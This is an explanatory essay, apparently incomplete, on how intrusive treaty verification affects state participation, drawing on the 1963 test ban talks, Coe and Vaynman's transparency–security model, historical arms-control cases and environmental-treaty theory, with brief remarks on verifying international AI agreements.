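# Intrusive verification and state participation in treaties, and what the tradeoff means for AI agreements

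## What intrusive verification and treaty participation mean

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom concluded it after eight years of talks. They had also tried to ban underground tests but failed, largely because the Soviet Union and the Western powers could not agree on how often inspectors could visit each other's territory. The treaty they signed provides for no inspections, and most of the world's states have joined it. Governments now considering agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. Verification is the process by which parties judge whether others are keeping an agreement, and it relies on monitoring, the gathering of information. Monitoring inside factories, bases or laboratories can catch more cheating, but it may also give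 states, and the companies that own the sites, a reason to stay out.

### The dispute over the number of inspections

A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but an underground explosion can be hard to tell from an earthquake. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and designed a network of 170 to 180 control posts on land and 10 on ships. They accepted that identifying the cause of some tremors would still require a visit to the site. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, which contains the treaty text and a history of the talks, later American underground tests showed that the experts' methods for telling explosions from earthquakes worked less well than they had believed. The negotiators therefore argued about how many suspicious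 tremors a year one side could send a team to examine on the other side's soil.

In August 1960 the United States proposed 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union three, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet government withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies", but offered two or three in December 1962. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the United States had already come down from between twelve and twenty to between eight and ten. His letter also addressed a misunderstanding. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without regular earthquakes. No interpreter had been present, according to the State Department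 Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The United States lowered its request to seven in February 1963. When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, Khrushchev refused any inspections, including the two or three he had offered earlier.

The two sides had not agreed on what an inspection was, even though their proposed numbers, seven and three, seemed close enough for a compromise. Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked at a news conference, "the number of what?" The American delegate, Stelle, gave his government's answer on 13 March 1963, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1963). The United States and Britain would choose which Soviet tremor to inspect, after submitting readings from at least four seismic stations. They would send a team of 20 to 28 people, with fourteen American and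 British technicians and the rest from states outside both military alliances. The team could move freely within an ellipse of 500 square kilometres, fly low over it, search above and below ground with its own instruments and, if necessary, drill. The Soviet Union would have the same rights in the United States and Britain. Seven such visits would have opened at most 3,500 square kilometres of Soviet territory a year, a tiny part of the country, but the Soviet government could not have known in advance which areas would be inspected.

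The science behind the quota was also in dispute. At the same meeting, Romania's delegate, Macovescu, quoted American politicians who had admitted that Washington relied on earthquake records from 1932 to 1936 and overestimated the number of earthquakes. Stelle had said earlier that the United States used the best data it had. Fewer ambiguous tremors would mean fewer visits, and the State Department's history links the move to seven to new information.

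The dispute over inspections was not the only reason the underground ban was lost. The Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission began preparing higher-yield underground tests in August 1963, the month the three governments signed the treaty, so at least one side had its own reasons to want underground testing to stay legal. The Office of the Historian reports that Rusk had concluded in 1962 that haggling over the number of inspections was useless when Soviet officials kept saying they would accept none. The Moscow negotiators turned to a draft the United States and Britain had written in August 1962, which covered only the environments where both sides thought their existing systems could detect a violation, and they finished in ten days.

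### What the treaty restrained and what it left free

In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union set off 117 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. From 1964 on, the three original parties to the treaty set off none there. They moved their tests underground, which the treaty allows so long as no radioactive debris crosses the border of the testing state. The yearly figures in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, add up to 1,199 underground explosions by these three states between 1964 and 1996, about twice as many as they had set off in all environments before 1964.

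The treaty did much better at reducing fallout. *Temporal variations of 90Sr and 137Cs in atmospheric depositions*, which draws on more than 63 years of measurements around Tokyo, reports that global fallout began to decline after 1963. Tests by France and China, which did not join the treaty, slowed the decline. Together they carried out 69 atmospheric explosions from 1964 onwards. The last French one was in 1974 and the last Chinese one in 1980, according to the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*.

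The Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* lists 125 parties as of May 2026. This breadth is weak evidence that the absence of inspectors drew states in, because most of the 125 had no nuclear weapons to test. They gave up very little by joining, and would have given up little with inspectors too. France, which would have given up a great deal, stayed out even though the treaty had no inspections. Its government had long maintained that its tests would continue until there was agreement on nuclear disarmament. A treaty's prohibitions can keep a state away, as can its inspections, so a fair test of intrusiveness has to separate the two.

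### Five questions about intrusiveness

Intrusiveness is how much access verification requires and how much it reveals beyond whether a party is complying. It depends on who inspects, where they inspect, how much notice they give, what they may record, and whether the inspected party can refuse.

Most of these issues came up in the test ban talks. The Soviet Union wanted a council of three (one Western, one Communist and one neutral member) to run the control system, and the United States wanted a single administrator. Khrushchev suggested limiting inspections to earthquake zones. Kennedy objected that tremors in places where earthquakes are rare would be the most suspicious. Soviet negotiators at first asked for a veto over all the system's important operations, while the Americans wanted fact-finding to be as automatic as possible. Advance notice matters because a state with weeks to prepare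 can move or hide things.

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2023), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), includes declarations, national technical means and on-site verification among the standard techniques. The table sets out five common methods, roughly from the least access to the most, though treaties vary in the details.

| Method | Who looks | Where | Notice | What they may record | Can the inspected party refuse? |
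|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | A rival state | Wherever its satellites and sensors reach | None | Whatever shows from outside | No, but it can conceal |
| Declarations | The state itself, which reports to the others | Sites and activities on an agreed list | Fixed reporting dates | What the state chooses to report | It can omit or lie |
| Remote sensors | An international body or a rival, through instruments | Agreed locations | None, since recording is continuous | One or a few kinds of signal | Only by breaking the agreement |
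| Routine inspections | Usually international inspectors | Declared sites | Scheduled, or short notice after random selection | Records, equipment and samples that the rules list | Not the visit, but often some of the access |
| Challenge inspections | Inspectors sent at another party's request | A suspected site, declared or not | Short | Evidence that bears on the suspicion | Depends on the treaty; usually it can limit access |

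The order is approximate, because a method can score low on one question and high on another. National technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence) come first because no foreigner enters the country, but the observed state has no right to refuse them. Declarations involve no visitors, but a rival may learn more from a full list of sensitive sites than it could from its satellites.

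Remote sensors can also require visits by foreign personnel. In 1963 the United States wanted seven automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", on Soviet territory; Khrushchev had proposed three. Under the American plan, foreign personnel would have needed to visit each station up to eight times a year to collect data and maintain the sealed instruments.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, allows both routine and challenge inspections. On a routine visit, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check whether a plant's declaration is accurate, according to the UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance* (2016) for British companies. A challenge inspection starts from an accusation. Any member can request one at any facility on another member's territory, declared or undeclared, according to the Center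 for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research group. The visits that Stelle proposed in 1963 resemble challenge inspections, since the suspicious side would have chosen the place.

Managed access, the usual way to make visits of either kind tolerable, is a set of rules that let the inspected party shield secrets that have no bearing on compliance. A host might cover a piece of equipment, switch off screens, or let inspectors pick a few rooms at random. Stelle's proposal contained an early version. The host could exclude a sensitive defence installation from the inspection area, but had to explain the exclusion in a report. The other side could then inspect the rest of the area, or cancel without using up one of its seven visits. A cheating state could hide a violation by declaring the building sensitive. Stelle's remedy was to treat abuse of the exclusion as grounds for leaving the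 treaty, but that is a severe response to a suspicion nobody has been able to confirm.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. Its government first signs the treaty to approve the text and signal that it intends to join. The state then ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in the legislature, and becomes bound by it. A treaty enters into force, meaning it starts to operate, when the condition set in its text is met.

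The Partial Test Ban Treaty went through all of this in about two months. The three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August 1963. The US Senate gave its consent on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, and Kennedy ratified the treaty on 7 October. Only the three original parties had to ratify it for it to enter into force, which it did on 10 October, when they deposited their documents. Every other state became bound on the day it deposited its own. Some took much longer. The *UK Depositary Status List*, which covers documents deposited in London, records that Argentina signed in August 1963 and ratified in November 1986. Algeria also signed in August 1963, but the list has no ratification for it.

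A treaty's condition for entry into force can matter as much as the number of ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which extends the ban to underground tests, cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Nine of them still had not done so as of September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

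### Two ways to measure participation

Participation is the set of states that an agreement binds. One can measure it by counting these states or by adding up their shares of the activity the agreement regulates.

Suppose 100 states together produce 1,000 tonnes of a dangerous chemical a year. Two of them produce 400 tonnes each, and the other 98 produce the remaining 200 tonnes. The 98 small producers ratify a treaty limiting production, but the two large ones do not. Participation is then 98 percent by number of states but 20 percent by share of output, so the treaty does not cover most of the production. If only the two large producers had ratified, participation would have been 2 percent by number of states and 80 percent by share of output.

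At its start, the Partial Test Ban Treaty resembled the second case. It bound three states when it entered into force. According to the Acronym Institute's table, those three had carried out 457 of the 461 atmospheric explosions (99 percent) up to the end of 1963. By this measure, the other 122 members have added almost nothing to the treaty's coverage.

The share also has a weakness, because it depends on the date. China held its first test in October 1964, so a calculation made in 1963 would have given it no weight. Current activity alone is also a poor basis, since states outside the treaty carried out every atmospheric explosion after 1963, partly because the members kept their promise. The capacity to carry out the activity is a better basis where it can be measured. A count of members is also useful because it includes states that do little now but could take up the activity later.

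### What an outsider can see of AI training

For AI, the activity in question would most often be the training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training is a very long calculation that uses large amounts of data to adjust a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It needs compute, or processing capacity, from many thousands of specialised chips that are linked together in data centers and often run for weeks or months. It also needs a great deal of electricity and the code that runs the training. Satellites can photograph a large data center, its cooling equipment and its power connections, and electricity suppliers know roughly how much power it draws. Chips are harder to follow because they are small and buyers can resell them, but manufacturers keep sales records and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Code,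 data and model weights are files that an observer outside the building cannot see. The observer also cannot reliably tell whether the chips are training a new model, answering users' questions with an existing one or doing some unrelated calculation. Seismologists in 1963 had a similar difficulty, because they could often locate a tremor but not establish its cause.

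## Why a state that means to comply may still refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a complaint like the Soviet one about "NATO spies" can be sincere, even if it sounds like the excuse of a state that planned to cheat. They also argue that the fear behind such complaints has prevented many arms agreements. Some American officials thought the Soviet complaint sincere at the time. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix cites a top secret paper written for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963. According to that paper, the main Soviet worry was military, since visitors to Soviet territory might learn the locations of targets.

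Coe and Vaynman think a state that means to comply may still refuse inspectors because of the transparency–security tradeoff: monitoring that proves compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. Earlier theories attributed the shortage of arms agreements to the fear of secret cheating, which Coe and Vaynman consider an incomplete explanation. A state that wants to prove it is not arming can let its rival look around, and with enough access the rival would catch any cheating, so neither side would have to trust the other. If states still refuse, access itself must harm them in some way.

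### The model

Two states, A and B, divide a disputed good, such as territory or influence, that is worth 1 in each period. B might arm, and A wants to stop it. In each period A either offers B a share or takes a costly step against it, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The costly step ends the game in conflict, and each side receives a fixed amount, its conflict value. If A makes an offer, B chooses to be open or closed to monitoring and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.

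After accepting A's offer, B secretly decides whether to try to arm. An attempt reduces B's payoff by k and succeeds with probability λ. Everyone sees a success immediately, and it raises B's conflict value to n, so A has to offer B more from then on. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. A never receives a false alarm. Both sides value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, so the good is worth 1/(1 − δ) over all time.

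Openness can also improve state A's prospects in a conflict and worsen those of state B, the one being inspected. Inspectors may recruit informants or identify targets, and aerial photographs may show how weak B's other forces are.

Without a deal, B refuses inspectors and tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or fights. B refuses inspectors because letting them in would give A an advantage in a fight. It isn't trying to hide its attempts to arm, since A expects them anyway.

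In a deal, B refrains from arming and A rewards it with better offers. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends, and the two sides get a and b. Let S be the gain from having a deal, which is 1/(1 − δ) − a − b. A deal without inspections (Proposition 2 in the article) is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(n − b) − k

where τ is the chance of detection when B is closed. The right side is what B can expect to gain from one secret attempt. The left side is what it can expect to lose. S is the most that A can pay for compliance, and B forfeits it if the attempt succeeds, or if it fails and A notices.

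A deal with inspections has to meet two conditions (Proposition 3). The transparency requirement is the inequality above, with τ now the chance of detection when B is open, and with a and b adjusted because A may punish B by attacking while B is exposed. The security requirement is

1 + δw − k + δ[λn + (1 − λ)c] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

where w is A's conflict value while B is open and c is what B can expect without a deal once it has closed again. Each side has a way out of the deal. A can attack while the inspectors' findings are fresh, and B can expel the inspectors and start to arm. The deal must give each side at least as much as its way out, and the inequality holds when the total is large enough to do this for both.

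The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of openness, and the security requirement sets a maximum. When the minimum exceeds the maximum, any inspections thorough enough to deter B from cheating would also give A enough of an advantage that it would rather attack than keep the deal. B foresees this and refuses, although both sides would be better off if B could disarm and A could promise not to exploit what it learned. If openness did not reduce B's security, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could open up enough to make detection almost certain without losing anything.

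Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both states can arm and inspect each other. No deal is then possible if the tradeoff is too severe for either state.

### A worked example

Suppose δ is 0.9, so the total to divide over all time is 10. An attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.2. B's conflict value is 7 once it has armed. While B is closed and unarmed, the conflict values are 5.6 for A and 3.5 for B, and A detects a failed attempt with probability 0.2.

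With no deal, B could keep trying until it succeeded, which is worth (0.9 × 0.2 × 7 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 4.14. A can get 5.6 by fighting and will not accept less. Together they would need 9.74, but B's attempts would use up 0.36 of the original 10 on average, leaving only 9.64 to share. A therefore fights, and A gets 5.6 while B gets 3.5. The conflict destroys the remaining 0.9, so S is 0.9.

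A deal without inspections fails because B expects to gain more from a secret attempt (0.9 × 0.2 × (7 − 3.5) − 0.1 = 0.53) than it expects to lose (0.9 × (0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.29). A would need a detection chance of about 0.57 to deter B.

Now let B open up. Assume that each unit of added detection moves 0.5 of conflict value from B to A, so that A's becomes 5.6 + 0.5(τ − 0.2) and B's becomes 3.5 − 0.5(τ − 0.2). S stays at 0.9, because what B loses A gains. The transparency requirement is then

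0.81(0.2 + 0.8τ) ≥ 0.18[3.5 + 0.5(τ − 0.2)] − 0.1

which holds when τ is at least 0.63.

The security requirement depends on what B gets by expelling the inspectors and arming, which is −0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 3.5) = 3.68. To match that, the deal must give B 3.68/0.9 = 4.09 from the next period on. That leaves at most 5.91 for A, which will keep the deal only if its conflict value is no higher than that. Solving 5.6 + 0.5(τ − 0.2) ≤ 5.91 gives τ ≤ 0.82. Any level of openness between 0.63 and 0.82 works.

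If each unit of added detection shifts 1 unit of conflict value, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.71 and a maximum of 0.51.

| Conflict value moved from B to A per unit of added detection | Minimum openness | Maximum openness | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | No limit | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.82 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.51 | No |

The minimum rises down the table because a better-informed A must receive more to stay in the deal, which leaves less to reward B. In the bottom row, a detection chance of 0.75 would be enough to stop B from arming in secret, but A's conflict value would then be 6.15, more than the deal could give A while keeping B in. With these numbers, no deal is possible once the shift exceeds about 0.68.

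Nobody has measured this shift for a real pair of states. Coe and Vaynman instead look at what officials believed about the risks. They expect the tradeoff to be worse for small, easily hidden activities and for sites that hold other secrets. For example, inspectors would need to visit a few large plants to verify a ban on producing nuclear material, but they might have to visit many military bases to verify a ban on turning that material into bombs.

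### Iraq, 1990–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations resolution required Iraq to declare its weapons programmes and accept whatever monitoring the inspectors considered necessary. It also tied the lifting of sanctions to disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association. The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons of mass destruction in the summer of 1991, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center research seminar notice. Yet its officials kept acting as if they had something to hide.

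Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States could not have relied on its own intelligence. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the war, and most of its biological programme came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors therefore wanted to enter the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

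On captured tapes, Saddam Hussein and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to the regime's security. Investigators found after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had no hidden weapons, although the obstruction would also fit a government that was hiding them, as the office that guarded Saddam had done earlier.

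Iraq is an imperfect example of a state that meant to comply, because it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. It also differs from the model, in which both sides know how much openness would harm B. Senior American officials largely did not know how much it would harm Iraq, and they read Iraq's refusals as evidence of guilt. The war therefore resulted partly from a misunderstanding that is not part of the model.

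The article *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) gives a different explanation. Iraq's leaders had little reason to reveal more, because new revelations made the lifting of sanctions unlikely and continued denial kept them in place. The leaders also had trouble controlling their own officials, which would help explain why the officials' behaviour did not change after Saddam ordered them to cooperate fully in August 1995. The leaders may have held back both because they feared for the regime and because they had lost hope that sanctions would be lifted.

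Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that the Iraq War would not have happened without the tradeoff. Scholars still disagree about why the United States invaded (Stieb 2023, *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*). Some think the main reason was fear of Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists. Others think the Bush administration wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, in which case full access for inspectors might not have prevented the war.

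### Warships and aircraft between the world wars

The naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships but did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty wrote in 1921 that it would soon hear of a new one "from one source or another". Spies could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought this hardly mattered.

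The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and any country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Only inspectors could have checked such limits. Inspectors had checked them in Germany after the First World War, and Britain and France thought the system had worked, but Germany had lost the war and could not refuse inspection.

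Britain was free to refuse inspectors and did so. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some British stocks of war material had become dangerously low, and that the shortage was safe only as long as other countries did not know about it. The minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers worried especially about France, because Britain had promised to help defend it against Germany and inspections would have shown that the promise was hollow. A state can therefore have reason to hide weakness from its friends as well as its rivals. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

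An alternative explanation is that governments wanted to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little support for it in conference transcripts and internal British and American papers. They also cite the historian E.H. Carr, who wrote that each state in later negotiations argued that the weapons it relied on most were defensive. The comparison between ships and aircraft is their cleanest evidence, because the same governments negotiated over both in the same years. Although the naval limits were easy to monitor, Japan abandoned them in the mid-1930s after political changes at home.

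### From the missile freeze to SALT I

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers and allow extensive inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. Many American officials did not want them either, because Soviet visitors to American plants might have learned about warhead design. SALT I, the first agreement to limit the two countries' long-range nuclear missiles, succeeded in 1972 without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better spy satellites. Launchers could be counted from space but the missiles themselves could not, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix dates SALT I to 1979, the year of SALT II, and so overstates the gap between the two negotiations.

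A freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, a disadvantage that had largely gone by the 1970s. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, also doubt that satellites alone explain the change. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space launch facilities by 1962 but could not separate the civilian programme from the military one, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the satellites had improved, but missiles and space rockets had also become easier to tell apart, because the missiles sat in underground silos while the space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites.

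This makes no difference in the model, because either change raises A's chance of detecting an attempt while B is closed to inspectors. In the worked example, B does not need to admit inspectors once that chance reaches 0.57.

Coe and Vaynman also describe the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, as a case where narrower inspections made the tradeoff tolerable. By their count, the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows that the tradeoff arose in important rivalries, but not how much of the spending it caused.

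### The argument from domestic politics

Many earlier writers on verification knew that states feared spying but considered domestic politics the bigger obstacle. In the United States, hawks demanded more inspections than the Soviet Union would grant, while doves would have settled for fewer. Coe and Vaynman reply that this quarrel depended on the tradeoff. Hawks and doves disagreed about how likely the Soviet Union was to cheat and how much damage cheating would do, but their quarrel would have ended if inspections had carried no risk, because both governments could then have accepted as many as the most suspicious hawk wanted.

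The reply works better against hawks who fear cheating than against politicians who dislike the limits themselves or want something in return for them. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that governments must want a deal before verification matters, and that Washington, Beijing and Moscow currently do not want one enough. Their leaders do not think the lack of an agreement will be catastrophic, and each side fears that looking eager will invite demands for political concessions, for example over Ukraine. He also finds it hard to imagine a deal that no significant faction in the US Congress would oppose.

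Vaynman has since given politics a larger role, in *Enemies in Agreement*. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that upheaval inside a rival state makes new ones more likely. A government that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less sure when the rival gets a new leader. It may then risk a deal, but only with heavy monitoring. On this account, politics helps to decide when states try for an agreement, and the tradeoff limits which agreements they can reach.

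### How technology affects the tradeoff

Almost every military technology has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the prospects for an agreement depend on two features of the technology. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on what the objects look like, how states develop and deploy them, and how quickly a civilian version can be converted to military use. When distinguishability is low, monitoring has to be more intrusive to catch cheating. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector who checks one item is likely to see many others that the agreement does not cover.

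Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed category over time, so there are 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 (2 cases) | Agreements with few or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft (16 cases) |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspections, but tolerable ones: nuclear technology (6 cases) | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 (5 cases) |

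Nuclear technology shows why inspections can be acceptable even when civilian and military uses look alike. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so only a visit can determine which it is doing. But nuclear plants are separate from most other military activity, so an inspector there learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

Limits on space weapons became harder to verify as satellites gained more uses. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American analysts were confident they could recognise one carrying a nuclear weapon. By the late 1970s armed forces and businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible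 to verify, and that the disclosures required for inspections could pose an unacceptable risk.

States reached only one agreement in the dead zone, a ban on biological weapons, and it had serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe studied only five cases, relied on their own judgment to classify each technology, and set aside other influences, such as the balance of power. Their results fit the idea that technology narrows the choice of agreements, but cannot establish how much technology matters compared with politics. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too.

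### When the secret belongs to a company

The secrets in Coe and Vaynman's model are military, and losing them hurts B only if A uses them in a conflict. But a company may start losing sales as soon as an inspector passes its production process to a competitor, even if both governments keep the agreement. This loss is a cost of compliance, like the inspectors' salaries. Coe and Vaynman leave the monitoring budget out of their model because it is usually tiny beside the cost of arming, but they accept that a large enough cost could prevent a deal even without any security risk. In the worked example, a deal saves the two sides 0.9, so a commercial loss of that size would cancel the whole gain if nobody else profited from it.

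Compensation can help with commercial losses in a way it cannot with military ones. In the bottom row of the worked example, no payment would save the deal, because A's offers to B are already a form of payment and there is too little to keep both sides in. A government could pay a company for what inspections cost it, but it is hard to price a stolen process or prove that an inspector took it.

A government worries mostly about its rivals, but a chemical firm may worry just as much about an inspector from an allied country with a large chemical industry. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral body could inspect and report only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to keep everything else secret, and Iraq could not trust UNSCOM to do that. A firm would also need assurance that no competitor could buy its secrets from the inspectors.

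Inspections may do the most commercial harm in the countries where they pose the least military risk. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to carry few security risks where the press is free and civilian companies own the sites. But those companies may hold valuable trade secrets, and their model does not include the risk of exposing them.

The evidence on commercial secrets is thinner than on military ones. Drawing on American records, Vaynman and Volpe report that West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage against the nuclear industry. The officials mentioned no wider military risk and saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb. During negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. States still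 concluded both the nuclear and the chemical treaty, so in these two cases commercial fears affected the terms of inspection without preventing an agreement.

The two kinds of secret are not always easy to separate. Vaynman and Volpe point out that industrial espionage becomes a security problem when it makes an adversary more powerful. The company and its government then have the same reason to object. When the loss is purely commercial, their interests can diverge, because the whole country gains from the agreement while a few firms bear the loss. Those firms can lobby the legislators who vote on ratification.

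## Whether strong monitoring reduces ratification: theory and treaty data

If inspections give governments and firms reasons to object, treaties with strong monitoring should have fewer members. Many scholars of international relations expect fewer states to join an agreement the more it demands, whether in obligations or in monitoring, and call this the depth-versus-participation dilemma. Researchers have tested it mostly on environmental treaties, which are numerous and often open to every country. They have found stronger evidence that obligations deter states from joining than that monitoring does, but environmental monitoring seldom involves the military secrets that made the Soviet Union and Iraq refuse inspectors.

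### Why demanding agreements may stay small

In the early 1990s several scholars pointed out that states usually keep their treaties even though violations go unpunished, and concluded that enforcement mattered little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that most treaties ask states for little more than they would have done anyway. They compared such states to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays easy pieces. They defined an agreement's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, a definition that covers obligations but not monitoring.

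Their example is two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent and consider cutting them. The deeper the agreed cut, the more a country gains by secretly keeping its tariffs high, and this gain grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. A country can punish cheating only by abandoning the treaty. The threat of doing so for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of doing so forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Since a country can only punish violations it notices, deeper agreements will often need better monitoring as well as harsher punishment.

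The economist Scott Barrett studied a different problem, free riding, in which a country stays out of an agreement but benefits from the members' efforts. *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification* (Spilker and Koubi 2016) cites his 1994 result that an environmental agreement among more than three countries is unstable. A simple model of free riding shows where the number three comes from.

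Suppose ten countries share a polluted sea. Each unit of pollution that a country removes is worth 1 to every country, and removing q units costs the country that does it q²/2. A country acting alone removes 1 unit. If k countries form an agreement and count the benefits to one another, each of them removes k units. The payoffs are then

member: k²/2 + 10 − k

outsider: k² + 10 − k − 1/2

A member compares its payoff with what it would get if it left and the remaining k − 1 members reduced their efforts in response. It stays only if (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, so the agreement can have at most three members. With three members, the ten countries together remove 16 units, compared with 10 without an agreement and 100 with full cooperation.

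A larger agreement can survive if it requires less of each country. If all ten countries promised to remove 2 units each, a country that left would gain only 0.5, provided the others carried on, and some damage to its reputation might be enough to keep it in. If they promised 10 units each, it would gain 40.5 by leaving. *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa accepted for publication in 2022, describes this as the usual result of the classic models, in which many countries join only when the targets are well below what would be best for all of them together. Later models, in which countries can join at different times, give more hopeful results.

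In the ten-country model, no country cheats, and countries stay out to avoid the obligations. Monitoring could still affect who joins. A state that plans to ignore its promises gives up almost nothing by joining an unmonitored treaty, but monitoring would deter it. A state that is willing to comply if others do may be more likely to join when it can check on them. Theory therefore does not settle whether monitoring lowers membership. If monitoring mainly keeps out states that would have cheated, the treaty loses little without them.

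### When members can take on different obligations

In a 1998 article, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that agreements starting with few members tend to become deeper. In their model, the members vote on a single policy that applies to all of them. For example, suppose eleven states are numbered by how much pollution they want to allow, with state 1 the strictest. If all eleven vote by simple majority, they will choose the level that state 6 prefers. If only states 1 to 5 form the agreement, they will choose the stricter level that state 3 prefers, so admitting the more reluctant states weakens the rule for everyone.

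Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that this result depends on the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. In his model, one state proposes a list of members and a separate pollution limit for each. The agreement takes effect only if every listed state accepts. If any refuses, another state may make a proposal. The tradeoff disappears because a reluctant state can join with an easy limit without loosening anyone else's, and leaving it out would only lose the reduction it was willing to make.

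Many treaties allow such differences. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set different greenhouse gas targets for different countries. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did not require its members to have equal emissions. It took effect in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of the main chemicals. Gilligan accepts that some agreements need a single policy, such as the one that created the euro.

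Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, point out that offering every state the same deal wastes incentives on states that would have joined for less, while many separate deals take more effort to negotiate. The tradeoff between breadth and depth may also fade with time. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, expect to find it in a group's first trade agreement, when members want different things, but not in later ones.

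Gilligan's solution probably works less well for monitoring than for targets. Giving a state an easier target does not make its violations harder to detect, but exempting it from inspection lets it cheat undetected. Even uniform inspection rules burden members unequally, because a country with no relevant factories has nothing to inspect.

### The results from 211 environmental treaties

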